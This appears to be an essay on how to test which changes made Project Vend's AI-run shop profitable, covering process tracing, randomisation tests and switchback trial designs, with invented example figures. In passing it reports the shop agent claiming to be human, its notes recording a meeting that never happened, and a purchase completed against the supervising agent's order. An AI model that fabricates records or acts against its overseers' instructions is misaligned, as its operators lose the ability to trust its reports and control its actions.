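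|---|---|---|
| Footfall, from entry badges | Holidays, remote work, office events | Says nothing about how hard customers haggle |
| Sales at a staffed canteen | Appetite, seasons, office events | May lose customers to a better-run shop |
| Free drinks taken from the staff fridge | Demand for the same products | Also competes with the shop; someone has to count the cans |
| Andon Labs' machines at other companies | Seasons, supplier prices | May receive the same new tools, and use other models |
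| Second machine in the same office | Almost everything | Probably changes set-up on the same day |

In phase one, Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to an employee fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept charging for it after a customer pointed this out.

Competition and spillover bias the estimate in opposite directions. If an improved shop takes customers from the canteen, the canteen's sales fall, so the model underestimates the profit the old shop would have made and the change looks better than it is. If Andon Labs copies a successful tool to its other machines, their profits rise too, and the change looks worse than it is.

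Footfall is probably the best comparison series to start with, because nothing Claudius does is likely to change how many people come to work. But it doesn't measure whether customers stopped pushing for discounts, which is the most important rival explanation in Project Vend. A weekly count of discount requests would measure that directly, but a stricter Claudius would also discourage people from asking, so the count is useful before a change but unsafe as a comparison series after it.

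### What Anthropic would have to publish

An outsider could use software to read the weekly profits off Anthropic's bar chart, as Turner and colleagues did with published graphs for 137 of their 190 series. But the customer database is the only change to the set-up labelled on the chart, so it is the only one whose effect an outsider could even try to estimate, and other, unlabelled changes may have been made in the same weeks.

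A proper analysis would need the following:

- Weekly profit for each location from the first week, with every term of the profit formula on a separate line.
- The full change log, including outside events such as the laser etcher.
- The largest few transactions on each side of every change, so that readers can remove them.
- At least one comparison series for each office. Badge entries per week would do, and as totals they reveal nothing about individual employees.

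According to the Oman Observer, Andon Labs already displays revenue and balance in real time on a screen at its Stockholm café, where an AI manager called Mona runs on Google's Gemini model. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days and that running the model often costs as much as the day's revenue or more. Upgrading to a more expensive model could raise sales there and still deepen the loss, so revenue alone would not be enough to judge the change.

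Even if the full data were published, they would cover at most 17 weeks of the old set-up, from March to late June 2025, including the weeks of the cube losses. An outsider could use them to estimate the package effect with a wide margin of error, and perhaps the effect of one component if the log showed long periods without other changes before and after it was introduced.

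## Tracing one change through the shop's own logs

A week's profit is the sum of many small events, such as a price Claudius quoted or a discount it refused. Slack has a record of many of these events, with the text and time of each message. An analyst can use the messages to check whether a change worked in the way its builders intended, which can't be determined from weekly totals.

If the payment links raised profit, customers must have paid through them, and unpaid orders must have become rarer. The links didn't cause the rise if nobody used them, even if profit doubled in the week the shop introduced them.

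Political scientists call this kind of checking *process tracing*. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The evidence can be a single event or a count of many. The analyst first writes down the path from cause to outcome. Van Evera's *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* gives the general form: A causes B because A causes q, which causes r, which causes B. For the payment links, q is payment in advance and r is the fall in unpaid orders. Each step is a smaller causal claim that the analyst can test against the record.

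### Two tests for a piece of evidence

Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, grades evidence by how surely we would find it if the explanation were true, and whether anything else could have produced it. A *hoop test* checks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. His example is whether the accused was in town on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but if he was, so were many other people. A *smoking-gun test* checks for evidence that could hardly exist unless the claim is true, such as a gun still smoking in the suspect's hand. Finding it nearly settles the matter, but not finding it means little, because few murderers are caught holding the gun.

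Much evidence is weaker than either. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dog does nothing on the night a racehorse disappears. This hints that the dog knew the visitor, but doesn't prove it. Collier also warns against applying the categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends newer methods that use probabilities. The basic rule is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

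With invented probabilities, the tests compare as follows:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Odds multiplied by, if found | Odds multiplied by, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hoop test | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Hard hoop test | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 0.025 |
| Smoking-gun test | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |

*The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney 2012) explains the difference between the two hoop tests. Passing a hoop test supports a claim more strongly when the evidence would be rare if the claim were false. For example, if Claudius's new prompt made it check prices, it must have run web searches. But it ran some in phase one as well, so finding a few searches is weak evidence for the claim. Finding a search before almost every quote would be much stronger evidence.

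Missing evidence counts against a claim only if the logs would have contained it and somebody searched them properly. Andon Labs' staff mostly skim the logs, so a claim doesn't fail a hoop test just because they don't remember something.

### The CEO's path to profit

For Seymour Cash to raise profit by curbing Claudius's generosity, four things had to happen.

| Step | What the logs should contain | What Anthropic reports |
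|---|---|---|
| Claudius asks Cash before making a concession | Requests to Cash, dated before the concession | Roughly 900 decisions or more |
| Cash refuses | Denials | More than 100 |
| The refusal holds | No later concession to the same customer for the same thing | Nothing |
| The shop gives up less money | A lower total cost of concessions | Changes in the number of concessions, but no dollar amounts |

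Claudius did bring requests to Cash, so the claim passes the hoop test for asking. The evidence from refusals looks much weaker. Anthropic reports that Cash denied over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of about 89 per cent.

A CEO this lenient can hardly have cut discounts by 80 per cent by refusing them. If all 900 requests had been for discounts, the refusals would have cut the number by only about 11 per cent. Refusals could explain the whole fall if just 125 requests were for discounts and Cash refused 100 of them while approving all 775 other requests. That pattern is possible but would be odd, and anyone with the logs could easily check for it. Anthropic also says that better prompts helped to curb Claudius's unwise discounts, so it gives two explanations for the same fall.

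Cash could also have reduced discounts without refusing any, if Claudius expected a refusal and turned customers down itself. The evidence would be messages in which Claudius declines a request and mentions Cash's rules, but the order of the messages matters. When Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer, it backed off after another employee objected and added that the job "would need CEO approval anyway". Someone searching the logs for mentions of the CEO might credit Cash with preventing the hire, although the employee's objection came first.

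It is also unclear whether Cash's refusals were final. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund recalls Claudius pleading that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Cash agreeing to an exception. If Claudius asked again after a refusal and succeeded, the counts would include the case as both a denial and an approval. If this happened to 40 of the 100 denials, the 900 decisions would cover 860 separate cases, and Cash would have refused only 60 of them in the end, or 7 per cent. The analyst should therefore count each case once, by its final outcome, rather than count individual messages.

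A firm order from Cash doesn't prove that anything changed. Backlund describes a later incident where Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the order was complete. Someone who read only the log of Cash's instructions could conclude that Cash strictly controlled purchasing, and would need the purchase record to see that the order went through anyway.

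Published figures provide a test of whether Cash enforced the rule against "pricing under 50% margin". The Decoder describes a chart of profit margins by product in which the shop's branded hats lost 50 per cent. Anthropic says the hats sold very cheaply and that it isn't sure why. If Cash had enforced the rule on every product, hats sold after the rule was made could not have lost money. The test isn't conclusive, because the hats may have sold before Cash made the rule, or the rule may never have covered Clothius's merchandise.

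### What the concessions cost

The last step is about money, but the published figures are all counts. Suppose the shop made the concessions in the "before" columns below over some period before Cash. The "after" columns apply Anthropic's reported changes and keep the average cost of each concession the same. All the starting numbers and dollar amounts are invented.

| Concession | Average cost | Number before | Cost before | Number after | Cost after |
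|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $5 | 100 | $500 | 20 | $100 |
| Free items | $10 | 20 | $200 | 10 | $100 |
| Refunds | $15 | 10 | $150 | 30 | $450 |
| Store credits | $15 | 10 | $150 | 20 | $300 |
| **Total** | | **140** | **$1,000** | **80** | **$950** |

Discounts fall by 80 per cent and the total number of concessions by 43 per cent, but the shop saves only $50, or 5 per cent. It would save nothing if the average refund or credit cost $16.67 instead of $15, and above that figure Cash's arrival would coincide with larger losses. If refunds and credits cost $5 each, the total cost of concessions would fall from $800 to $450.

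We can write the general condition without inventing any numbers. Let D, G, R and C be the dollars that the shop lost on discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits before Cash arrived. If the average size of each concession stayed the same, the total cost fell only if

0.8D + 0.5G > 2R + C

Anthropic could settle this by publishing four dollar amounts that leave out refunds for goods that never arrived, since the shop owed customers that money and wasn't doing them a favour.

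This evidence shows only that Cash was a weak filter, perhaps because it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. It isn't enough to support Anthropic's suspicion that the business made money "in spite of the CEO." To conclude that Cash reduced profit, we would need the dollar amounts, the cost of the all-night chats, and some measure of the effect of its sales targets. The targets could have helped if, for example, Claudius stocked more of the popular products after Cash demanded 100 sales in a week, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did.

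The opposite claim, that the shop could not have become profitable without Cash, is easier to attack. Mahoney shows that if an intermediate step is enough to produce an outcome, anything necessary for the outcome must also be necessary for that step. Suppose quoting prices above cost was enough to make the shop profitable. Claudius started doing this more reliably because of its own new prompt and tools, so Cash would not have been necessary. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that pricing above cost was enough, because a shop can quote sensible prices and still give the money back in refunds.

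### Fewer discounts or fewer requests

A count of discounts also leaves out how often customers asked for one. Suppose customers asked for 200 discounts before Cash arrived and Claudius granted 100. If they asked 200 times afterwards and received 20, the share granted fell from 50 to 10 per cent, and the shop had become much stricter. If they asked only 40 times and received 20, the share stayed at 50 per cent, and the shop was no stricter than before. Discounts fell by 80 per cent in both cases. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking, so we need the share of requests granted to tell whether the shop became stricter.

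The rate can also be misleading, because a stricter shop discourages some customers more than others. Suppose that 150 of the 200 original requests were casual and 50 came from persistent hagglers, and that Claudius granted 40 per cent of the casual requests and 80 per cent of the persistent ones. The shop then gave 60 + 40 = 100 discounts, a rate of 50 per cent. After the change, only 10 casual requests and 30 persistent ones remain, and Claudius grants 20 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. That makes 2 + 18 = 20 discounts from 40 requests, so the overall rate is still 50 per cent even though Claudius is stricter with both groups. It would therefore be best to report separate rates for different kinds of request, such as first and repeated requests.

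Refund counts are more useful as a share of sales. Anthropic doesn't say whether its figures allow for the machines added during phase two. If sales tripled over the same period, a tripling of refunds would mean the refund rate didn't change, and a doubling of store credits would mean credits per sale fell by a third. Cash would then look considerably better than it does from the raw counts.

Calculating any of these rates requires finding and counting the requests, including those that Claudius refused. Petersson recalls in the interview that Andon Labs once grouped all the agents' messages by similarity and had a language model label the groups, one of which was religious and existential talk. The same technique could pick out requests for leniency. A person should check a random sample of the labels, ideally without knowing whether each message came before or after the change, because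 expecting the shop to become stricter may bias their judgment.

### The claim about procedures

Anthropic is much more positive about procedures than about the CEO, and says one of its "most impactful" changes was a prompt that makes Claudius check price and delivery time before quoting. Claudius should then search more often, which should make its quotes more accurate, reduce sales at a loss, and raise profit.

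Anthropic says that prices tended to rise and waits became longer, and these side effects are the best evidence for this path. Several changes could have raised prices, including a profit-minded CEO. But a CEO who wants more sales has no obvious reason to make Claudius quote later delivery dates, and neither do customers who are tired of haggling. We would expect longer waits if Claudius had begun to look up real delivery times. This isn't conclusive, because a newer model might have checked without the prompt, and the new browser could have found better information. Anthropic also says the research tools "helped a lot as well".

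Accurate quotes also affect profit directly. Suppose ten customers each ask for an item that costs the shop $25. Without checking, Claudius quotes $20, all ten buy, and the shop loses $50. With checking, it quotes $32, only four buy, and the shop earns $28. Even with no sales at $32, the shop would avoid the $50 loss. But if Claudius had already been quoting $30 and selling to all ten, raising the price to $35 and keeping four customers would lower the shop's profit from $50 to $40. The value of checking therefore depends on how often Claudius used to quote below cost.

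Anthropic doesn't publish that figure or any other comparison of quotes before and after the prompt, and it doesn't compare the effect of procedures with that of the model upgrade. Nothing in the published record supports ranking the two, though a heading in The Decoder says structure drives profitability more than "raw intelligence". Both may have helped, so evidence for the prompt isn't evidence against the model. Collier's addendum cites work by the political scientist Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations don't always exclude each other.

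The logs could test the claim directly. For each request for a new product, the analyst would record:

- whether Claudius searched before it quoted
- the quoted price and what the item would actually have cost the shop
- the promised delivery date and the actual one
- whether the customer bought.

The comparison would cover all such requests in the weeks just before and just after the prompt, while the model and tools stayed the same. The first check is whether Claudius searched more often after the prompt. If it was already searching before 90 per cent of its quotes, that rate could not have risen much. The next checks are whether fewer quotes were below cost and whether the shop earned more per request. Profit per request is a better measure than profit per sale because it counts the customers who didn't buy at the higher prices.

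When a request ended without a sale, the shop never bought the item and so has no invoice for it. If the analyst drops these requests, the old quotes will look worse than they were, because customers are more likely to accept a price that is too low. Staff could instead look up the cost of a random sample of the unsold items, using prices from about the same date.

### Why researched quotes are a poor comparison

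When Claudius was free to choose which quotes to research, it probably didn't choose at random. It might have looked up a strange metal part and quoted a price for a familiar soft drink from memory. Comparing researched quotes with the others, without using the dates, could therefore mix the effect of research with differences between the items, even though both kinds of quotes appear in the same weeks, under the same model and with the same customers.

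Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 of 100 requests are for unusual items and 60 are for familiar ones, and that research makes quotes more accurate for both.

| Requests | Average error with research | Average error without | Number researched | Number not researched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual items | $5 | $20 | 36 | 4 |
| Familiar items | $1 | $2 | 6 | 54 |
| **All requests** | **$4.43** | **$3.24** | **42** | **58** |

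Research makes Claudius more accurate. Claudius's average error would be $2.60 if it researched every request and $9.20 if it researched none. Researched quotes are still off by more than the others, $4.43 on average against $3.24, because most of them are for unusual items, whose prices are hard to guess.

The bias can also make research look better than it is. An employee who pressed Claudius for a quick, cheap quote may have got an answer without any search, and the low price would then be partly due to the pressure. Comparing similar items would not fix this, and comparing equally pushy customers would work only if the analyst could reliably judge pushiness from the messages. The problem gets worse after the new prompt, because the only unresearched quotes left are those for which Claudius ignored its instructions, and whatever made it do so may also have affected the price.

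The analyst should therefore compare all requests that arrived under the prompt with all those that arrived without it, whether or not Claudius did the research. This measures the effect of giving the instruction, including the times it failed, which is what a shop owner considering the same prompt would want to know. The two groups would still come from different weeks. Applying the prompt to requests at random would remove that difference.

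## Switching one shop back and forth between set-ups

The builders can randomly choose which requests get a rule about checking prices. A CEO agent is harder to test this way, because Seymour Cash set targets and margins for the whole shop. Instead, they could randomly choose which weeks to run the shop with the CEO and which to run it without. The shop would then be its own control, with the same machines and mostly the same customers. Psychologists and education researchers have long studied single patients or pupils this way, in *single-case designs*.

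### Withdrawing a change and bringing it back

Project Vend moved from an old set-up, A, to a new one, B, and stayed there, so any confounder that arrived with B can explain the result as well as B can. If the result reverses on a return to A, a confounder becomes a much less plausible explanation because, as Bulté and Onghena (2008) point out, confounders are unlikely to lose their effect just when the treatment ends. Suppose profit fell when Andon Labs removed the CEO and recovered when it brought the CEO back. The laser etcher could not have caused this if the shop had it throughout.

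The usual version is ABAB, which gives three chances to see an effect: the change from A to B, the return to A and the second change to B (US health department, HHS Office of Population Affairs, *Using Single-Case Designs to Build Evidence*, 2023). The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which rates research for the US Department of Education, requires three such chances at three different times. Its highest rating also requires at least six data points in the first A phase and five in each of the other three, or 21 weeks of weekly profits. Three data points per phase, or 12 weeks, can earn a lower rating. Project Vend would fail these standards because its builders never went back to the old set-up.

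The Clearinghouse makes an exception for results that don't vary. Three weeks with no unpaid orders would count as a full phase, since a fourth week would probably add nothing. Payment links might keep unpaid orders at zero, but weekly profit varies too much to qualify.

A return to A is informative only if the outcome can go back too. The Clearinghouse checks this by comparing every data point in the second A phase with every one in the first. If the later one is better in more than 85 per cent of the pairs, the outcome is judged not to have returned and the study gets a lower rating. Suppose a shop loses $120, $80, $100, $60, $90 and $110 in the six weeks before it gets a CEO, and $70, $50, $85, $40 and $65 in the five weeks after the CEO is removed. The later week is better in 26 of the 30 pairs, or 87 per cent, so this shop would fail the check. Perhaps its customers had stopped haggling,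 or Claudius had kept the CEO's rules in its notes. The Clearinghouse itself calls its threshold "relatively arbitrary and novel".

### Staggering one change across product lines

Some changes still have effects after the builders withdraw them. For these, the HHS guide recommends a *multiple baseline design*, which introduces the same change to several cases at different times. One shop can be enough, because the Clearinghouse also accepts several outcomes of a single case, provided that there are at least three start times.

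Andon Labs could have introduced the price-checking rule for imported food in week 7, for metal goods in week 12 and for clothing in week 17, and ended the trial after week 21. The first line would then have six weeks without the rule, and the last would have five weeks with it, which is the minimum for the highest rating. The outcome would be each line's weekly profit per request. If each line improved when the rule reached it, while the other lines stayed the same, an outside cause could explain the results only if it had affected each of the three lines just as the rule was introduced there.

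The weak point of this design is that Claudius is one agent with one set of notes. After it learns to check the price of chocolate, it might start checking the price of tungsten too, and the metal goods would improve ten days or a month before the rule applied to them. The rule would then seem to have less effect on metal goods than it really had.

### Drawing the date by lot

Builders can choose the date of a change at random so that they don't make it in response to a bad week. Levin, Ferron and Gafurov, in *Improved Randomization Tests for a Class of Single-Case Intervention Designs*, credit the idea to the psychologist Eugene Edgington. The method needs only one change and no return to the old set-up. Michiels and Onghena (2018), in *Randomized single-case AB phase designs*, note that an AB design, which has one phase before the change and one after, is the same as an interrupted time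 series, so a random date can strengthen the analysis of an ordinary weekly record.

Suppose the record will last 29 weeks and the builders want at least five weeks on each side of the change. The change can then take effect in any week from 6 to 25, which gives 20 eligible dates. A date drawn at random from these does not depend on last week's profit. An event already due in week 14, such as an office party, has a 1 in 20 chance of coinciding with the change.

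*Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline AB design* stresses that researchers must fix the list of possible start dates before the draw and give every date the same chance. It adds that this is sometimes impractical or unethical, as with patients on a waiting list for therapy. The builders of a vending business have less reason to avoid it, since starting a CEO agent three weeks later does little harm to anyone.

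A *randomised switchback* assigns a set-up to each block of time at random. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) explain in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* why ride-hailing companies use it. If a company tries a new pricing algorithm on some of a city's drivers, those drivers change their behaviour and affect the others, so the company switches the whole city back and forth between algorithms. A shop has a similar problem, because all its customers draw on the same stock, cash and notes.

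### How a randomisation test works

Random assignment also supplies a way to judge the result, the *randomisation test*. It has six steps:

1. List every schedule that the builders would be willing to run.
2. Choose one schedule from the list at random.
3. Run the shop on that schedule and record the profit in each block.
4. Calculate the difference between average profit with the CEO and without it.
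5. Keep the recorded profits as they are, and recalculate the difference for every other schedule on the list, as if the shop had followed that one.
6. Count the schedules that give a difference at least as large as the real one, including the real one, and divide by the number on the list. This is the p-value.

Suppose a shop has four blocks with profits of $80, $130, $160 and $100, and that the draw put the CEO in the second and third. There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four:

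| Blocks with the CEO | Average with the CEO | Average without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $105 | $130 | −$25 |
| 1 and 3 | $120 | $115 | +$5 |
| 1 and 4 | $90 | $145 | −$55 |
| **2 and 3 (the real schedule)** | **$145** | **$90** | **+$55** |
| 2 and 4 | $115 | $120 | −$5 |
| 3 and 4 | $130 | $105 | +$25 |

If the CEO made no difference to any block, each block's profit would have been the same under any schedule, and the schedule actually drawn would have had a one in six chance of giving the largest difference. The p-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, and would be the same even if the CEO had multiplied profits by ten.

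This reasoning depends only on the random draw, so the builders must actually make one. It does not require profits to follow a bell curve or weeks to be independent. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* describes the conclusion as a tentative causal inference that doesn't extend to a wider population. A small p-value would be evidence that Cash affected this shop in these weeks, but not that CEO agents affect shops in general.

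### How the schedule limits the evidence

No p-value can be smaller than one divided by the number of schedules on the list, so the design limits the strength of the evidence before the trial starts.

| Design | Possible schedules | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ABAB on dates that the builders chose | 1 | 1 |
| Four blocks, two of each set-up | 6 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| Six blocks, three of each | 20 | 1/20 = 0.050 |
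| One change date from 20 eligible weeks | 20 | 1/20 = 0.050 |
| Eight blocks, four of each | 70 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| ABAB over 24 weeks with random dates, at least three weeks per phase | 455 | 1/455 = 0.002 |

These values apply only if the builders predict the direction of the effect in advance. Otherwise, large differences in either direction count toward the p-value. In the example with four blocks, the schedule with the CEO in blocks 1 and 4 swaps the two set-ups in the real schedule and gives exactly the opposite difference, so the p-value doubles to 2/6. With eight blocks, the smallest possible p-value becomes 2/70, or 0.029.

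The last row comes from an example in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, with 24 measurements and at least three in each phase. Its test compares the sum of the two B averages with the sum of the two A averages. The test is weaker than the figure of 455 suggests, because many of these schedules differ by only a week and give almost the same result, so the real schedule is unlikely to stand out clearly from its neighbours.

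*A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions* notes that rules for mixing the set-ups more evenly also reduce the number of possible schedules. The 70 schedules for eight blocks include one with four blocks of the old set-up followed by four of the new, which has the same weakness as Project Vend. Excluding every schedule with fewer than three switches still leaves 62. A stricter rule, that no set-up may run for more than two blocks in a row, leaves only 34. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 2/34, or 0.059, so even a perfect result would miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

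### What one set-up leaves behind

Carryover distorts the measured effect more in a shop that switches often. Suppose the CEO is worth $100 a week, but only half of that gain appears in the CEO's first week, and half persists for one week after the CEO leaves. If the shop switched every week, every week after the first would gain $50, with or without the CEO, and the measured effect would be zero. With alternating two-week blocks, the weeks with the CEO would gain $50 and $100, and the weeks without it would gain $50 and $0. The measured effect would be $75 − $25 = $50, half the true effect. Discarding the first week of each block would give the right answer, $100.

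Short blocks leave few periods free of carryover, while long blocks allow few independent draws. Bojinov and his co-authors prove that, to minimise the worst possible error, blocks should be as long as the carryover, except the first and last, which should be twice as long. In a simulation with 120 periods and a carryover of two, this design had an average squared error of 26.8. Drawing anew in every period raised the error to 33.7, but using blocks of three periods raised it only to 27.9, so it is safer to make blocks slightly too long than too short.

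If the assumed carryover is longer than the real one, the estimated effect is noisier but still correct on average. If it is too short, the estimate is biased, although the randomisation test is still a valid test of whether the change had any effect at all.

The same paper suggests running two experiments that assume different carryover lengths and checking whether their estimates agree. This takes a lot of data. In a simulation with a true carryover of two periods, the check could not rule out a carryover of one after 1,020 periods (p = 0.163), though it did after 2,010 (p = 0.037). Bojinov and colleagues recommend a trial more than 100 times as long as the carryover, which would be about two years for a shop whose carryover lasts a week. The builders will have to judge the carryover length from what they know, such as how quickly stock sells. Similarly, the Clearinghouse has an expert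 on the subject decide whether carryover is plausible, and tells reviewers not to settle this from the study's own data.

In an AI-run shop, at least six things outlast a change of set-up:

| What persists | How it could affect a trial of the CEO | Can the builders reset it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius's notes | Cash's rule on margins stays in them after Cash has gone | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Customer database | Entries made with the CEO help Claudius later without it | Yes, but the shop loses recent records |
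| Stock | Goods ordered in one block sell in the next | Partly; staff can buy up the leftovers |
| Credits owed | Customers spend Cash's credits in a week without Cash | No, but the accounts can charge them to the block that issued them |
| Prices | They stay the same until someone changes them | Yes |
| What customers have learned | They know which requests work | No |

The notes need particular care because they can carry over events that never happened. After Claudius claimed to be human in the spring of 2025, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had not taken place. In its summary of its all-night chat with Cash, Claudius also mentioned "27 notes chronicling ultimate journey". If those notes existed, Claudius could have kept reading them in a block without a CEO.

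Most carryover makes two set-ups look more alike than they are, but customers can make them look more different. If employees worked out that Claudius was more generous when Cash, the CEO, was away, they might save their requests for those weeks. Concessions would then fall in the weeks with Cash and rise in the weeks without, making Cash look stricter than it would be if it stayed permanently.

### Resetting changes what the trial measures

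Restoring the notes, the database and the prices from the same saved copy at the start of every block would remove much of the carryover. But the trial would then measure only what a CEO achieves in its first two weeks. A CEO that needed months to find good suppliers would appear to have little effect, and so would a database that becomes more useful as it fills.

The builders could instead keep two sets of notes and reopen each one when its set-up returned. Each set-up would then learn from its own experience. However, after two or more weeks away, the notes would list stock that had since sold and orders that had already arrived, and Claudius might act on them. Agents in Andon Labs' simulations went badly wrong after similar mistakes about deliveries.

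Leaving everything in place measures the effect of switching the CEO on or off in a working shop. An owner who already pays for a supervisor wants to know this effect, so leaving everything in place suits the trial described below. A researcher who wants to compare two set-ups from the same starting point should reset as much as possible.

Some components are also much easier to reverse than others.

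- **Management structure.** Removing Cash is simple. Removing Clothius, the merchandise agent, would leave its designs and open orders behind.
- **Instructions.** Swapping the text takes a minute, although Claudius may have copied the old rules into its notes.
- **Tools.** The builders can withdraw access to a tool but not everything that it has already done. Customers who are used to paying in advance may go on doing so without payment links. A staggered introduction suits the customer database better than a withdrawal.
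- **Model.** A return to an older model is possible only while its developer still runs it. Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters test the set-ups of both phases, which suggests that Sonnet 3.7 was still available to it in late 2025. Even then, the old model in the real shop would inherit notes and customer records from its successors, so it would not be a true return to phase one.

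### A 16-week trial of the CEO

Cash, the CEO agent, is a good subject for a switchback trial because it is easy to remove and Anthropic suspects it did more harm than good. The trial would estimate the effect of having a CEO while the other components stay at their current settings.

The builders have to switch "the CEO" on and off as a fixed bundle: Cash itself, its Slack channel with Claudius, the targets, the requirement to ask for approval, and every line in Claudius's instructions that mentions a CEO. In blocks without Cash, Claudius decides alone. If staff approved discounts, the trial would compare an AI boss with a human one. Cash's job must also stay the same. By 2026 it was running new projects, so the simplest choice is to return it to its 2025 job of setting targets and approving concessions, and to start no new projects during the trial.

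For 16 weeks, the builders make no changes to the model versions, the tools, the rest of the instructions, Clothius, the number of machines, or the rules on when staff may remind an agent about profit. The same people should restock the shop in both conditions. The Clearinghouse treats a different teacher in each condition as a confounder, and different restockers would cause the same problem. If an urgent fix is unavoidable, the builders apply it to both set-ups and log it.

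Eight two-week blocks, four with the CEO and four without, can be arranged in 70 schedules, of which 62 have at least three switches. The builders publish those 62 and then draw one at random. Under the rule that Bojinov and colleagues recommend, a shop with a one-week carryover would instead toss a coin to choose the set-up in week 1 and in every week from 3 to 15. That allows far more schedules, but an unlucky series of tosses could leave almost no usable weeks with the CEO, whereas the fixed design guarantees four blocks of each kind.

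The builders discard the first week of every block because the shop is still selling the previous block's stock and honouring its promises. A special order can take longer than a week to arrive, so the builders count each sale in the week Claudius quoted the price, and each refund or credit in the week an agent granted it. They wait a few weeks after the trial before closing the accounts.

**How they compute the result.** Each block contributes one number, the profit of its second week, including the cost of running Cash. Suppose the draw and the invented results are as follows:

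| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Profit in second week | $120 | $210 | $160 | $90 | $240 | $150 | $180 | $230 |

The shop earned $135 on average with the CEO and $210 without it, a difference of −$75. Of the 62 schedules, only one other gives a more negative difference, −$85. Because Cash could have helped or harmed the shop, the test also counts the mirror images of these two schedules, so the p-value is 4/62, or 0.065. The trial would suggest that Cash costs the shop money, but the p-value would be just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The builders should publish the difference, the p-value and all 16 weekly profits, including the discarded ones.

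In this example the weekly profits are unusually steady, with a standard deviation of about $40 within each condition. With the $150 assumed for the weekly record, the standard error of the difference would be

150 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ $106

and an effect would have to be about $300 a week for an 80 per cent chance of detection. That is more than the shop's whole target profit of about $231 a week. To detect an effect of $100 a week, the trial would need about 72 blocks, or nearly three years. Correlation between weeks matters less here than in a single before-and-after comparison, because neighbouring blocks share any slow drift.

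The 16-week trial could therefore detect a CEO that ruins or saves the shop, but it would probably miss a modest effect on profit. It would help to add a second outcome, named in advance by the builders, such as the total cost of discounts, gifts, refunds and credits. That total is closer to what Cash does and probably varies less than profit, because it leaves out changes in what people buy. With four data points for each condition, the trial would also get only the Clearinghouse's middle rating for designs that alternate quickly. The highest rating requires five, which means ten blocks over 20 weeks.

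Running the trial at more locations would add evidence each week. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) extends the method to several units that each switch over time, and allows for carryover. In simulations with e-commerce data, its estimates had lower standard errors than those from comparable designs. The shops in New York and London could run the same trial, each on its own randomly drawn schedule.

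### Objections from the people running the shop

The main drawback of the trial is that other changes to the shop have to wait until it ends. Project Vend made about one change every two weeks, so a sixteen-week trial would postpone about eight improvements. The builders can keep a list and install them together afterwards, but a team that mainly wants a better shop may reasonably decide that the answer isn't worth the wait. The trial could also lose or save money. If the CEO is worth $100 a week, eight weeks without it cost the shop $800. If the CEO loses the shop $100 a week, those eight weeks save $800 compared with keeping it. Nobody knows which is true before the trial.

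After two good weeks with a CEO, there will be strong pressure to keep it. But two good weeks are weak evidence when profit swings by $150 from week to week, and stopping the experiment after a lucky block would make the CEO look better than it is. A safety limit is still sensible. For example, the builders could agree to end any block early if the shop loses more than $500 in a week. They should then keep that block in the results under its randomly assigned set-up, because leaving it out would hide that set-up's worst performance.

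Most customers would notice little, because they talk to Claudius, which stays in place throughout. Staff should tell them that a trial is under way but not which block comes next. The analysis by Bojinov and colleagues assumes that results never depend on future assignments, which is reasonable for a taxi passenger who can't know the next hour's fare. The assumption would fail in an office where people postponed their requests until Cash was away. Random order makes this harder, but anyone who has counted four blocks with Cash knows that the rest will be without it. Claudius might also reveal the next block to people who asked.

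Switching back is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the old model, and no later trial in the shop can then measure what the upgrade contributed. The best time to compare two models is therefore just after the new one comes out, while both are available and before anyone rewrites the instructions to suit the new one.

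## Dividing requests, customers or machines between set-ups

Two models can also work side by side while both are available. Comparing them over the same weeks avoids the main weakness of Project Vend's two phases, because a holiday, a new shelf or a fading interest in haggling affects both groups. The builders can divide the requests that reach one shop, the customers who make them, or whole machines between the models.

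### Which changes one shop can divide

When a request for a new product arrives, the software could choose at random, with equal odds, whether Claudius's instructions for that conversation include the rule to check price and delivery time before quoting. This would probably need little new code because, by Backlund's account, Andon Labs had already split Claudius into parallel branches that each handled one conversation, and each branch could receive its own instructions.

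A shop gets far more requests than it has weeks, so dividing requests between set-ups gives the builders more to compare than a 16-week switchback, which has only eight blocks. Suppose the shop receives 400 requests, half of them under the rule, and Claudius quotes below cost on about half of the others. The builders then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 14-percentage-point change in the share of quotes below cost.

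Dividing requests works for a change that acts on one request at a time and leaves nothing behind for other requests to use.

| Change | Can the builders divide it between requests? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking price and delivery time | Yes | It affects one quote |
| Payment links | Yes | Each order has a link or doesn't |
| CEO approval of concessions | Yes | Each concession needs approval or doesn't |
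| The CEO's sales targets | No | They apply to the whole shop |
| Model that talks to customers | Partly | Branches can use different models but share some memory |
| Model that plans stock | No | The fridge and the budget serve everyone |
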